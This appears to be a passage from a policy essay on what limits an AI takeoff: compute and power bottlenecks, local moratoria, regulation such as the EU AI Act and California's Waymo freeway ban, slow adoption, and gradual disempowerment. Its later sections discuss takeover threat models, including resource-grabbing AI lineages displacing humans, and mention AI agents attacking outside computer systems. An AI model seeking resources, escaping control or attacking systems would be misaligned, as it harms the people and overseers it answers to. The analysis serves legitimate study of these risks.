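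So far, the leading developers have not slowed down. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* shows that Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing threefold a year. Both rates are well above 2.2x a year, the growth rate that Epoch AI had expected lead times to reduce.

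A single developer can grow faster than the industry by taking over capacity that somebody else has built. Anthropic, for example, is now listed as the user of Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI owns. Such a deal gives a developer years' worth of construction at once, but it adds nothing to the world's supply, and this kind of growth can't go on indefinitely. If Anthropic's compute grew fourfold a year and the world's grew 2.5-fold, Anthropic's share would rise by 60% a year until there was little left to take. Long lead times may therefore still limit the industry as a whole, even if they haven't limited the individual developers the argument was about. The amount of capacity the industry adds has grown at a fairly steady rate since 2024, which is better than Epoch AI feared but is not evidence of acceleration.

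### Electricity

Power plants are one item among several in Epoch AI's table, but by late 2026 many people in the industry considered electricity the worst bottleneck. The insurance broker Howden found that power use by US data centres has risen by an average of 19% a year since 2000, while US grid capacity has grown by 2% a year, as Arshad (2026) reported in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*. These averages go back to 2000 and cover only the US, so they are weak evidence about the AI boom in particular or about the rest of the world.

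These growth rates are also less alarming than they sound, at least for the next few years, because data centres used only about 5% of US grid capacity in 2025. Growth of 19% on that share would require just under 1% of the grid's capacity, or about half of the 2% the grid adds in the first year. If both rates continued, data centres would need all of each year's new capacity by 2031, leaving none for new factories, homes or electric cars.

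Howden estimated that data centres would have to get up to 58% of their power, or about 110 gigawatts, from off-grid sources by 2030 to keep their share of the grid at 5%. Most of this follows from the two growth rates. Over five years, demand growing at 19% a year would multiply by 2.4 and a grid growing at 2% would multiply by 1.1, so a constant share of the grid would cover only 46% of data centres' demand. Howden itself thinks so much off-grid power is unlikely. Data centres are more likely to take a larger share of the grid, or many of them to open late. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projects that data centres could use up to 12% of US electricity by 2028, up from 1.9% in 2018.

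Electricity isn't scarce worldwide. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, which would be only about 3% of global demand. BloombergNEF's *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026) forecasts 2,354 terawatt-hours by 2035, or 7%. But it is hard to get a lot of power to one place within a year or two. Grid operators have to study how each large new user affects thousands of connected parts of the grid, which can take years. Arshad quotes Rob Gramlich of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, who said that after some 25 years of little growth in demand, US utilities "got out of practice on building new infrastructure". Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects 50% to 60% of data-centre projects to take longer than the one to two years their developers are counting on.

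Projects with a combined capacity of more than 2,500 gigawatts are waiting for a grid connection around the world, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*. This figure includes solar farms, wind farms and batteries, which would supply power, as well as data centres, which would consume it. Some of the queue results from how operators run their grids. The IEA thinks rule changes and better use of existing lines could make room for 1,200 to 1,600 gigawatts of the more advanced projects, as PV Tech reported in *Electricity demand to grow rapidly in ‘new era’ for energy, says IEA*. For example, an operator can let a line carry more power when the weather keeps it cool.

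Developers who don't want to wait for a grid connection can build their own power stations, usually gas-fired. The largest proposals in Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) are AI campuses of several gigawatts that would run entirely off the grid. But an off-grid site needs spare generators for breakdowns and maintenance. It also needs to handle swings in the AI servers' power draw, which can exceed half their rated capacity within a second. The IEA calculates that reliable on-site gas power requires 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the site's demand.

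Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and manufacturers can't keep up. Developers who turn to on-site gas to avoid waiting for a grid connection may therefore have to wait for turbines instead. The IEA doubts that on-site gas is a faster way to get power for the industry as a whole. Using satellite images, it found that builders had started work on only about a fifth of the planned US projects. It expects on-site gas to power 15 to 27 gigawatts of data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. The upper figure is about a quarter of Howden's 110 gigawatts.

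Flexible demand could be a cheaper way to connect data centres to the grid. A grid has to be big enough for the few hours a year when demand peaks, and it has spare capacity for most of the rest. A data centre that agrees to cut its use in those hours, or to run on batteries, can connect without waiting for new lines. The IEA recommends such agreements and thinks data centres could have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030. The arrangement suits training runs, which can pause, better than services with customers waiting for an answer.

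### Moratoria and votes

State and local governments can block a data centre even when the chips and power are available. In July 2026 New York became the first US state to pause construction of new large data centres, for a year, while it studies their effect on energy demand and makes them pay more for power or supply their own. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) cites a tracker that lists similar moratoria in 127 other US jurisdictions. Another tracker counts at least 75 projects blocked or delayed by opposition and other obstacles in the first quarter of 2026, worth about $130 billion, roughly as much as in all of 2025. On 3 November, voters rejected data-centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

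These decisions affect AI only by limiting new construction. A moratorium does not affect existing data centres or their chips, and most of the sites due to open in 2027 are already being built. Given lead times of one to three years, the November 2026 votes will mainly reduce the capacity that opens from about 2028. The capacity affected so far is also modest. At New Carlisle's cost per gigawatt, $130 billion of projects is about four gigawatts, or more if the published values leave out the chips, compared with the 60 gigawatts that Ontiveros and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis counted under construction in October.

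Developers whom one county turns away can also apply to another, but this becomes harder as opposition spreads. It has spread fast. One survey found that 71% of Americans oppose data centres in their area, up from 42% a year earlier. Energy costs are the main complaint, which suggests that companies could reduce some of the opposition by paying more of those costs. Cornell University researchers found that data centres on four US grids paid only $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs that their growth caused in 2025. The remaining $5 billion or so is little more than 1% of what the largest technology companies invested that year. Paying it would remove the complaint that households are subsidising some of the richest companies in the world, but it would not satisfy people who object to the noise, the water use or AI itself.

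Companies can also build abroad, though they have made limited use of this option. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Uptime Institute found that North America accounted for 80% of the power in the data centre proposals it identified in 2025. Projects in other countries can also face local opposition. Google had to halt work on two data centres in Finland after a local outcry led to an environmental review, according to The Week's *Data centers* (2026). Governments also care where the chips are, and Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, in *The Compute Coalition* (2026), expect AI infrastructure to shape the global balance of power.

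### Slower growth or higher costs

Predictions of shortage have a mixed record. In June 2025, S&P Global forecast that US data centres would need 58 gigawatts from the grid by the end of the year. The grid supplied about 64 gigawatts, 25% more than the year before. This is good evidence that utilities could deliver more than people expected, at least for one year. ITPro's *US data center power demand forecast to hit 106GW by 2035* reports that BloombergNEF raised its long-range demand forecast by 36% in seven months, but a higher forecast shows only that more people want power. The IEA's projections have held up well. Data centres' electricity use grew 17% worldwide in 2025, about as much as the IEA had expected.

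Estimates of how many projects will fail also need careful reading, because developers have proposed more data centres than AI companies need. Goldman Sachs thinks that only half of planned capacity may materialise in the near term, and Uptime Institute expects developers to build half of the proposals above 100 megawatts. But first-time developers account for almost half of the US pipeline, and many of them are announcing projects in the hope of finding a tenant, so building half of the total could still add a great deal of capacity.

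Forecasts differ most for 2027. Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expect 50 gigawatts of new capacity that year, about as much as the world had built by the end of 2024. The investor Brad Gerstner thought about 25 was more likely, but he called this a "hunch". SemiAnalysis has much better evidence. It has identified 40 campuses at an advanced stage of construction that should deliver more than 24 gigawatts in 2027, so Gerstner's figure leaves almost nothing for the hundreds of other sites. But SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to people who invest in the boom, and its article is careless in places, putting the value of leases signed in 2026 at $1.3 trillion in the subtitle and slightly under $1 trillion in the text.

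The IEA's projection fits Gerstner's number better. An increase of 465 terawatt-hours between 2025 and 2030 is equivalent to 53 gigawatts running continuously. Data centres fill up gradually and rarely draw all the power they could. If they used half of it on average, the world would need about 106 gigawatts of new capacity over the five years, or 21 a year. According to Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, the agency likewise counted 93 large AI sites in its November 2026 report, with a projected total capacity of around 50 gigawatts. It should be clear by the end of 2027 whether the IEA's projection is far too low or SemiAnalysis's is far too high.

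If SemiAnalysis is right about buildings, chips may become the constraint. Filling 50 gigawatts at New Carlisle's ratio would take 32 million H100-equivalents, almost three quarters of the world total that the July count implies. Ontiveros and colleagues suggest that memory and processors could replace power and data centres as the main constraint in 2027 and 2028. The Week quotes the Bloomberg columnist Chris Bryant worrying instead that AI companies could end up with "too many chips and not enough operable server farms". Informed people can worry about both shortages because no step in the supply chain is far ahead of the others. Similarly, the company whose permits and power both stood at 600 megawatts gained nothing from raising only one of them.

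Scarcity on this scale raises prices before it stops anything. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the units of text that AI models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Companies then charge more or ration use, and they also get more out of each chip. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. The supply of chips therefore limits AI use less than the chip count suggests.

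A shortage of money is the most likely cause of a real slowdown. The IEA says the largest technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025 and expects 75% more in 2026, or about $700 billion. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes an estimate that capital spending by five of them would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or run down their savings, and the pace of building would depend on whether lenders and shareholders still believed in the returns. If spending kept growing by 75% a year, it would exceed $6 trillion in 2030. Citigroup forecasts a little over $2.8 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure through 2029, which is about what four years at the 2026 level would total. Citigroup's definition is probably narrower, but its forecast still leaves little room for growth near the recent rate.

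Additions of computing capacity have been growing 2.5-fold a year. If spending accounts for 1.75-fold of that growth, the rest must come from getting about 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year. If spending levelled off, growth in additions would slow sharply, to about 1.4-fold a year for as long as chips kept improving at that rate. The IEA expects the physical bottlenecks to ease after 2030, as manufacturers of chips and electrical equipment expand, so money could become scarce while the shortage of turbines and memory was ending.

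Compute would grow about fourfold during an 18-month takeoff that began while it was growing 2.5-fold a year, but only about 1.7-fold during one that began after investment had levelled off.

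## The view that regulation and slow adoption are the binding constraint

People who see regulation and slow adoption as the binding constraint argue that AI will affect the world only as fast as institutions put it to use, however quickly the models improve. Their claim is about what Davidson calls the impact takeoff, so it is compatible with very fast progress inside AI companies.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the best-known version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they think people can keep it under control as a tool, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and because they expect its largest economic and social effects to take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so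 the word doesn't mean unimportant. They reject fast takeoffs, and they think drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be normal.

Their argument separates invention, which produces new AI methods and models, from innovation, which turns them into products, and from adoption and diffusion, which spread the products through the economy. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, gives an example from law. Building a better language model is invention, using it to power a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool everywhere is diffusion. Each stage is limited in how fast it can go, so a sudden improvement in models doesn't necessarily produce a sudden change in how lawyers work. Narayanan, in a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, added that there is a "big gap between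 models and products" and that tests of models don't show whether the products are useful.

In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan launched a research organisation to study these bottlenecks and restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly it has effects. They criticise people who think superintelligence will remove every bottleneck. They include some of the AI industry's strongest critics in this group, because those critics concentrate on slowing model development. They also criticise people who treat today's professions and procedures as fixed and want to make the technology fit them.

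Regulation and slow adoption are different constraints, although people usually discuss them together. Customers can ignore something that the law allows, so repealing a law helps only if it forbids something they want.

### What faster drug discovery would save

Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may greatly speed up the search for new drugs, but each drug must still go through clinical trials and approval. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says trials and approval typically take seven to eight years in both the United States and Europe. Suppose that finding a drug takes five years, a round figure chosen for the example, and that trials and approval take another 7.5.

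| Change | Discovery (years) | Trials and approval (years) | Total (years) | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | – |
| Discovery 10 times faster | 0.5 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 36% |
| Discovery 100 times faster | 0.05 | 7.5 | 7.55 | 40% |
| Trials and approval twice as fast | 5 | 3.75 | 8.75 | 30% |
| Discovery 10 times and trials twice as fast | 0.5 | 3.75 | 4.25 | 66% |

Making discovery ten times faster shortens the whole process by about a third. The general rule, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law, is that if a stage takes up a fraction p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

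1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Here p is 0.4 and s is 10, which gives a speedup of 1 / (0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.56. Even instant discovery would give only 1.67. Once discovery takes six months, speeding it up further could save at most another six months, while halving the time for trials and approval would save nearly four years. If discovery originally took three years instead of five, the tenfold improvement would save only 26% of the total time.

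The table follows a single drug and leaves out queues. Suppose hospitals and regulators can take on 100 new candidates a year, and faster discovery raises the supply from 100 to 1,000 a year. After one year, 900 candidates are waiting, and the last of them will wait nine years for its trials to start. Amodei expects something like this, and writes that without reform AI will "jam or overload" the system. But drug companies wouldn't have to submit everything they found. If AI helped them choose the best 100 of the 1,000, there would be no queue and patients would get better drugs, though they would get them hardly any sooner.

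Trials could also become shorter. Amodei points out that a drug with a larger effect needs a smaller trial, and that regulators designed the system assuming that most candidates fail or are unsafe. He wants agencies to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI predictions of toxicity or dosage in place of some experiments. Kapoor and colleagues likewise ask what prevents drugs from being tested by simulation, and complain that many people stop thinking once they identify trials as the bottleneck. But some of the delay is biological. Showing that a drug prevents strokes over five years requires a five-year trial, unless doctors trust some earlier sign that it works.

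### Waymo on the freeway

Driverless cars show what happens when a regulator has real power over the use of an AI system. The robotaxi company Waymo needs permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). It drove on freeways for years before it began offering passengers freeway rides in the state in November 2025. Incidents in construction zones led to a first restriction in May 2026, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide, made changes and gradually brought them back from late July.

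The changes didn't solve the problem. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the department calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept driving into zones where people were working. The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has corrected the fault.

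Waymo then also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It issued recalls as well (Chen, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). It plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

Waymo could still operate on city streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week. Most of these rides are in California. The state regulator counted 1,528,823 rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week, a record for Waymo in the state (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

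Waymo's overall safety record is good. The company calculates that over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, warned that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so data from older versions may be of little use in judging the current one.

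In an independent analysis of federal crash data for 2021 to 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo crashed less often than human drivers. Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo did slightly worse than people in Austin, where it had driven few miles, and a larger share of its crashes than of human drivers' crashes happened in the dark. The human average also includes drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

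The institute's figures don't cover highways, so none of this shows that the DMV was wrong. A car can be much safer than a human driver on city streets and still endanger a road crew on a freeway. A fault that returns after two months of corrections is also a good reason to withdraw a permit.

The benefit is also smaller when crashes are counted per mile with a passenger. According to Hubbard, Waymo's cars are empty for nearly half the miles they drive in California. If the same share applied to the institute's data, Waymo would have had about 2.5 crashes per million passenger-carrying miles. That would still be lower than 4.06, but by a little over a third instead of two thirds.

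The California DMV's rule clearly binds, since Waymo may not offer freeway rides in the state whatever it thinks of the risk. But Waymo also stopped them in Phoenix and Miami, where the DMV has no authority, so lifting the California ban would probably not have restored the service at once. Waymo needed a car that recognises a closed lane, and under the permit system, all freeway rides in California had to wait for one.

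### Hospitals, offices and chatbots

Medical AI shows that adopting a technology can change little even after regulators approve it. In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better than they could. Prospect magazine reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, was using more than 250 AI models and employed 55% more radiologists than when Hinton made his prediction. A lack of approval can't explain this, because by mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration's public list of authorised AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries, most of them in radiology.

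Radiologists do more than read scans, and hospitals may order more scans when reading them gets cheaper. The number of radiology jobs is therefore a poor measure of how AI has affected patients, since a larger staff using AI could be giving them faster and better diagnoses. The job numbers do show that a prediction about an occupation can be badly wrong even if the prediction about the technology was reasonable.

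Evidence from offices is similar. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to employment records. Chatbots were already common in the 11 occupations studied, and users saved about 3% of their working time on average. The study found no effect on earnings or hours in any occupation, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Amdahl's law helps explain such results, because a tool that does a tenth of someone's job ten times faster saves only 9% of the working day. However, the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before companies had AI agents that could work alone for hours, so they are much weaker evidence about 2026 than about those years.

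Chatbots spread with very little delay. More than a billion people use AI four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They needed no new equipment or approval, and a wrong answer to most of their questions would do little harm. Programmers adopted AI almost as quickly. According to Amodei, AI could barely write a sensible line of code four years earlier and now does most of the programming at the leading AI companies.

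Narayanan and Kapoor can explain part of this, since they analyse highly consequential tasks separately from less consequential ones. They can also reply that the number of users measures how far a product has spread but is weak evidence of how much has changed as a result, and the Danish results support them on that. Programming is harder for them to explain. The work is valuable and mistakes can be expensive, yet companies reorganised it within a few years, probably because changes to software are quick to test and easy to undo.

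The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, makes the more general objection that gradual early effects don't show that AI will go on behaving like earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor predict a slow start, but so do many people who expect a fast takeoff. Their predictions differ only once AI can do most of the work of adoption itself, by installing the software, rewriting the procedures and training the staff.

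### What the law requires in December 2026

Drug companies and robotaxi operators need permission before they can serve the public, but most new laws written specifically for AI mainly require companies to disclose information and manage risks.

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest of them. It regulates AI systems by how risky their uses are and general-purpose models by how capable they are. The EU published the Act in July 2024 and amended it in 2026, and it will take full effect only in 2028, according to *AI Act*, a European Parliament Research timeline updated in October 2026. The amendment, part of the Digital Omnibus package, gave companies 16 more months to comply with the rules for "high-risk" uses, as Mills (2026) explained in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. These uses include many in hiring, education and policing. The amendment did not delay the duty to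 tell people when they are dealing with AI. It also kept the original date for the EU AI Office's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*.

| Law | Main requirement | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, transparency | Tell people when they are dealing with AI | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Document models; assess and reduce the risks of the most capable | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
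| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Risk management, data governance, human oversight | Delayed to 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | Much the same | Delayed to August 2028 |
| California, SB 53 | Publish safety procedures and test results; report serious incidents | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Due on 1 January 2027 |

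According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, by the policy professor Philip Haynes, the Digital Omnibus simplified the Act's duties for smaller organisations but extended its restrictions on harmful uses, such as non-consensual sexual deepfakes. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In Raposo's view, the EU has only given itself more time.

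Amodei describes the California and New York laws, and one that Illinois passed in early 2026, as transparency legislation. He welcomes an executive order from the Trump administration as an incremental step towards a greater federal role. But he argues that the risks now justify much more, and compares the most capable models to aircraft, which need certification. Under his proposal, independent testers would examine every model above a certain amount of compute for its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape control or automate AI research. The government could then block a release that posed unacceptable risks. The fact that he had to propose this power suggests that existing federal law did not clearly provide it.

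No law in the table is publicly known to have stopped or delayed the release of a leading model. This is unsurprising because the American laws let a company release a model once it has published the required documents, the strictest European duties haven't started, and the AI Office has had its powers for only four months. The laws may still have changed what companies test and disclose, which most of them were meant to do.

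Older laws have had more effect. In 2023 Italy's data-protection authority used privacy law to make OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT from the country, and the service returned about four weeks later. The DMV used its ordinary power over vehicle permits to act against Waymo five days after the last incident. In both cases an official could order a particular company to stop. Amodei's proposal would give officials a similar power over models.

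Legislation is also slow compared with AI development. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, seven years before it will fully apply. The time between the Act's publication and its full application is more than twice as long as the 18-month takeoff in Gan's model. Amodei thinks even policymakers who are now open to acting are at least a year behind.

### Time gained and benefits lost

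Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time" to decide how to use AI. If firms take ten years to adopt what models can already do, workers have longer to retrain and legislators can learn from early mistakes. Waymo's failures at a few construction sites injured nobody, but the same fault could have caused a national emergency if every taxi and lorry in the country had been running the same software.

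Slow adoption gives extra time mostly to people outside the AI companies. Alignment researchers gain little from it, because the models they have to understand keep improving while hospitals and law firms delay adopting them. Slow adoption may even reduce what researchers learn. In Gan's model, a company does half its usual safety learning by studying its deployed systems, and it would learn less from systems that few people used.

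Slow adoption can indirectly hold back model development by limiting the revenue that pays for it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI raises economic output and the extra output pays for more compute. Slow sales weaken this loop. The largest technology companies are close to spending more than their operations bring in, so a few years of disappointing sales could slow data centre construction more than any AI law has so far.

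Delay also harms people. If a drug works, patients go without it for as long as it is delayed, and if self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, keeping them off the road means more crashes. Kapoor and colleagues give resistance to self-driving cars as an example of defending existing arrangements in a way that harms the public. Their example fits city streets better than freeways.

Rules on use also slow good uses more than bad ones, because a company with a cancer drug has to wait for approval, while a criminal who uses a model to break into a bank ignores the rules. Amodei worries that regulation slows the benefits while the risks "loom large", so he wants stricter rules for the most capable models and faster approval for the medicines they help to discover. Someone who thinks that institutions set the pace of AI can agree with both proposals, because together they treat approval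 as a process to improve, not just one to keep or remove.

### Use inside the companies

Rules on sale and use hardly affect what a developer does with its own models. A company can set thousands of copies of an unreleased model to work on the next one without needing a customer or a product licence. Most of the usual obstacles to adoption are also missing, because the work is software, the users are experts, and a few managers can decide to reorganise how it is done. The amount of code that AI now writes at the leading companies supports Davidson's guess that adoption delays there would be short.

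Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration could well be confined largely to AI research. They distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making AI training more efficient, from the broad ones that most valuable work requires, and show that the narrow ones could accelerate alone. They also think political and regulatory limits could substantially slow deployment even after AI research had begun to accelerate by itself. Amodei's plan would test models for their ability to automate research, but the power he proposes is to "block or deter deployment". Its effect inside a company would depend on whether the law counted internal use as deployment.

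Defenders of the normal-technology view can reply that a model in a data centre harms nobody until it has some access to the world. It needs a laboratory to make a virus, a bank to move money and a badly protected network to break into. Society can put defences at each of those points, regardless of who built the model or what its goals are. Kapoor and colleagues therefore regard alignment as one defence among several and want resilience to become central. They also doubt that AI research is about to start accelerating on its own. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

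The reply is strongest where harm requires physical steps that somebody can inspect, such as ordering DNA, and much weaker for anything a model can do over the internet. The OpenAI agents that attacked outside computer systems needed only an internet connection, not customers or a regulator's approval. Resilience also depends on the same institutions that the argument says are slow to adopt AI. Hospitals, banks and water companies would have to find the money, replace old systems and retrain staff. If they need ten years to adopt useful AI, they may well need as long to protect themselves against dangerous AI.

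## The view that a smooth and aligned takeoff can still go wrong

Some researchers think a takeoff could go wrong even if it were slow and every AI system did what its developers and users wanted. Most arguments about alignment, regulation and compute assume that such a takeoff would go well. But these researchers think people could keep their homes, their votes and perhaps a generous income, and still lose any real say in what governments and companies do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts this loss as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way to get it back. Depending heavily on AI isn't enough, since people may still be able to replace a system they depend on.

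### Why institutions serve people

The best-known version of the argument is in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). It begins with the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but not automatically. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought. A government that needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content.

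Suppose AI becomes cheaper and better than people at nearly all of this work. A company that keeps its human staff loses business to one that doesn't. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens prosper. AI also produces most of what people read and watch, so it shapes what they want. Each manager or official who hands a task to AI may be deciding sensibly, and the AI may do exactly what they ask. AI also helps institutions that already profit from something harmful, such as addictive entertainment, to do more of it.

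People might try to use one system to correct another, such as by asking the state to replace lost wages. But they would then depend on the state for income at the same time as it stops depending on them for revenue. Meanwhile, companies that profit from automation spend money to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss of influence, which people could suffer while getting richer, from an absolute one, in which they can no longer secure what they need. They think the process could end in extinction, because keeping people alive takes resources that more competitive systems could use for something else.

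The nearest real examples are rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, argues that these states have little incentive to look after their people, and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are rich countries with extensive public benefits. However, both are monarchies whose subjects have little say in government, so they fit the idea of a relative loss quite well. Norway also earns a great deal from oil, but it was a democracy before it found any and remains one, so institutions built beforehand can apparently survive a change in where the state's money comes from.

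Two of the premises are open to doubt. The argument assumes that today's institutions serve people well enough to correct themselves, which *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions. If they don't, preserving them won't be enough. The other doubt is that people's work may keep some value. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* points out that some goods are "human-intrinsic", as when an audience pays for a concert because people are performing it. That might preserve some wages but much less bargaining power, because a strike by musicians doesn't stop essential services such as electricity.

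### A benign takeoff that ends badly

Raemon reaches a bleaker conclusion in *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, while granting a good deal of optimism:

- Nobody manages to halt or centrally control the takeoff.
- Superintelligent AI has a moderate chance of being somewhat nice.
- Experiments on near-human AI teach researchers a reasonable amount about slightly stronger systems.
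- Defensive technology stops any AI that tries to improve itself explosively.
- Researchers never fully solve alignment, and groups of powerful, partly aligned AIs come to dominate the solar system.

Raemon guesses that most biological humans then die, die out or have to give up their humanity within 10 to 80 years, but considers 80 years very unrealistic.

The reasoning draws on the economist Robin Hanson. Digital minds are easy to copy and modify, and at least a few lineages will try to seize as many resources as they can. While there are spare resources, the other lineages can leave Earth alone. Once they run out, the lineages that grab the most leave the most descendants, so it isn't enough for the first generation of AIs to be kind. Raemon compares ordinary people to weaker societies facing an expanding empire.

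If grabby AIs start with a millionth of all resources, they need to grow about 19% a year faster than everyone else to hold as much as everyone else in 80 years. To get there in ten years, their holdings must roughly quadruple every year relative to everyone else's. With an advantage of 1% a year, it would take about 1,400 years. A large advantage isn't absurd for minds that work hundreds of times faster than people, but there may be no advantage if other AIs police the grabby ones.

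Raemon agrees that AIs who cared about the outcome could build such a safeguard, and says this would count as a solution. They would have to do it early, because even a year's delay could give fast-running AIs many generations in which to stop caring. One commenter replies that nobody watching the first industrial steam engines in 1712 could have planned for all their consequences, and that trying to plan for the unknown may make things worse. The commenter doesn't claim that improvising is likely to work, and Raemon also admits to being very uncertain.

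The argument gives a reason to doubt that a smooth takeoff would be safe. It applies less to an aligned takeoff, because one of its premises is that alignment remains unfinished. Kulveit and colleagues make the stronger claim that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough for safety.

### Owners, voters and courts

Tom Davidson, who produced the estimates of takeoff speed, replied to the paper in rough notes titled *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that if people earn no wages but own all the capital, all income still goes to people. Even if AIs were paid, they are easily copied, so competition between them could push their wages down to subsistence, and governments could tax whatever was left. Davidson expects this to concentrate power among a few owners and officials, which he considers a serious danger but a different one from all humans losing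 power.

Beren Millidge doubts that owners of capital would keep control. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, he compares them to the landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the political system but lost its dominance within 100 to 200 years. The best returns came from factories and railways, often through new firms that reinvested their own profits and needed little outside money. An investor today can't buy a share of every start-up either. Commenters objected that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average, and others answered that this counts only the families that survived. Nobody in the exchange had figures for what became of the aristocracy as a whole.

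How much owners lose depends on whether they fall behind once or keep falling behind. Suppose people own 99% of all wealth. If their holdings grow 20% a year and the other 1% grows 30%, their share drops below half after about 57 years, though by then they are more than 30,000 times richer than when they started. If both grow at the same rate, people keep their 99% indefinitely. Davidson thinks AI investment advisers would let people keep up, which is plausible if the advisers are loyal and their clients can legally buy what the fastest growers buy.

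Ownership also depends on a state that enforces it. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) compare ways of sharing the proceeds of AI by how much control they give citizens. A universal basic income gives people money but leaves control of the companies with their owners and the state. A sovereign wealth fund makes the state a shareholder on citizens' behalf, and "universal basic capital" gives each citizen shares of their own. The option that gives citizens the most control is a set of switches that let them shut down some of the machines, which would replace the power to strike. Trammell and Ho use the switches mainly to illustrate the principle, and acknowledge that such switches could be very dangerous.

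Rich countries already support many people whose labour earns little, especially the elderly, which is good evidence against fatalism. But most taxpayers who fund pensions expect to draw one themselves, and pensioners vote in large numbers. Robot owners have no similar reason to expect to need a basic income.

Courts depend on the state in the same way. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents operate through a new kind of corporation, the "A-corp", and considers the objection that this would hasten gradual disempowerment. It argues that the returns from automation will flow somewhere regardless, and that human owners would be unlikely to want to let an AI spend the company's assets on its own goals. It adds that the remedies for other kinds of disempowerment will probably be political.

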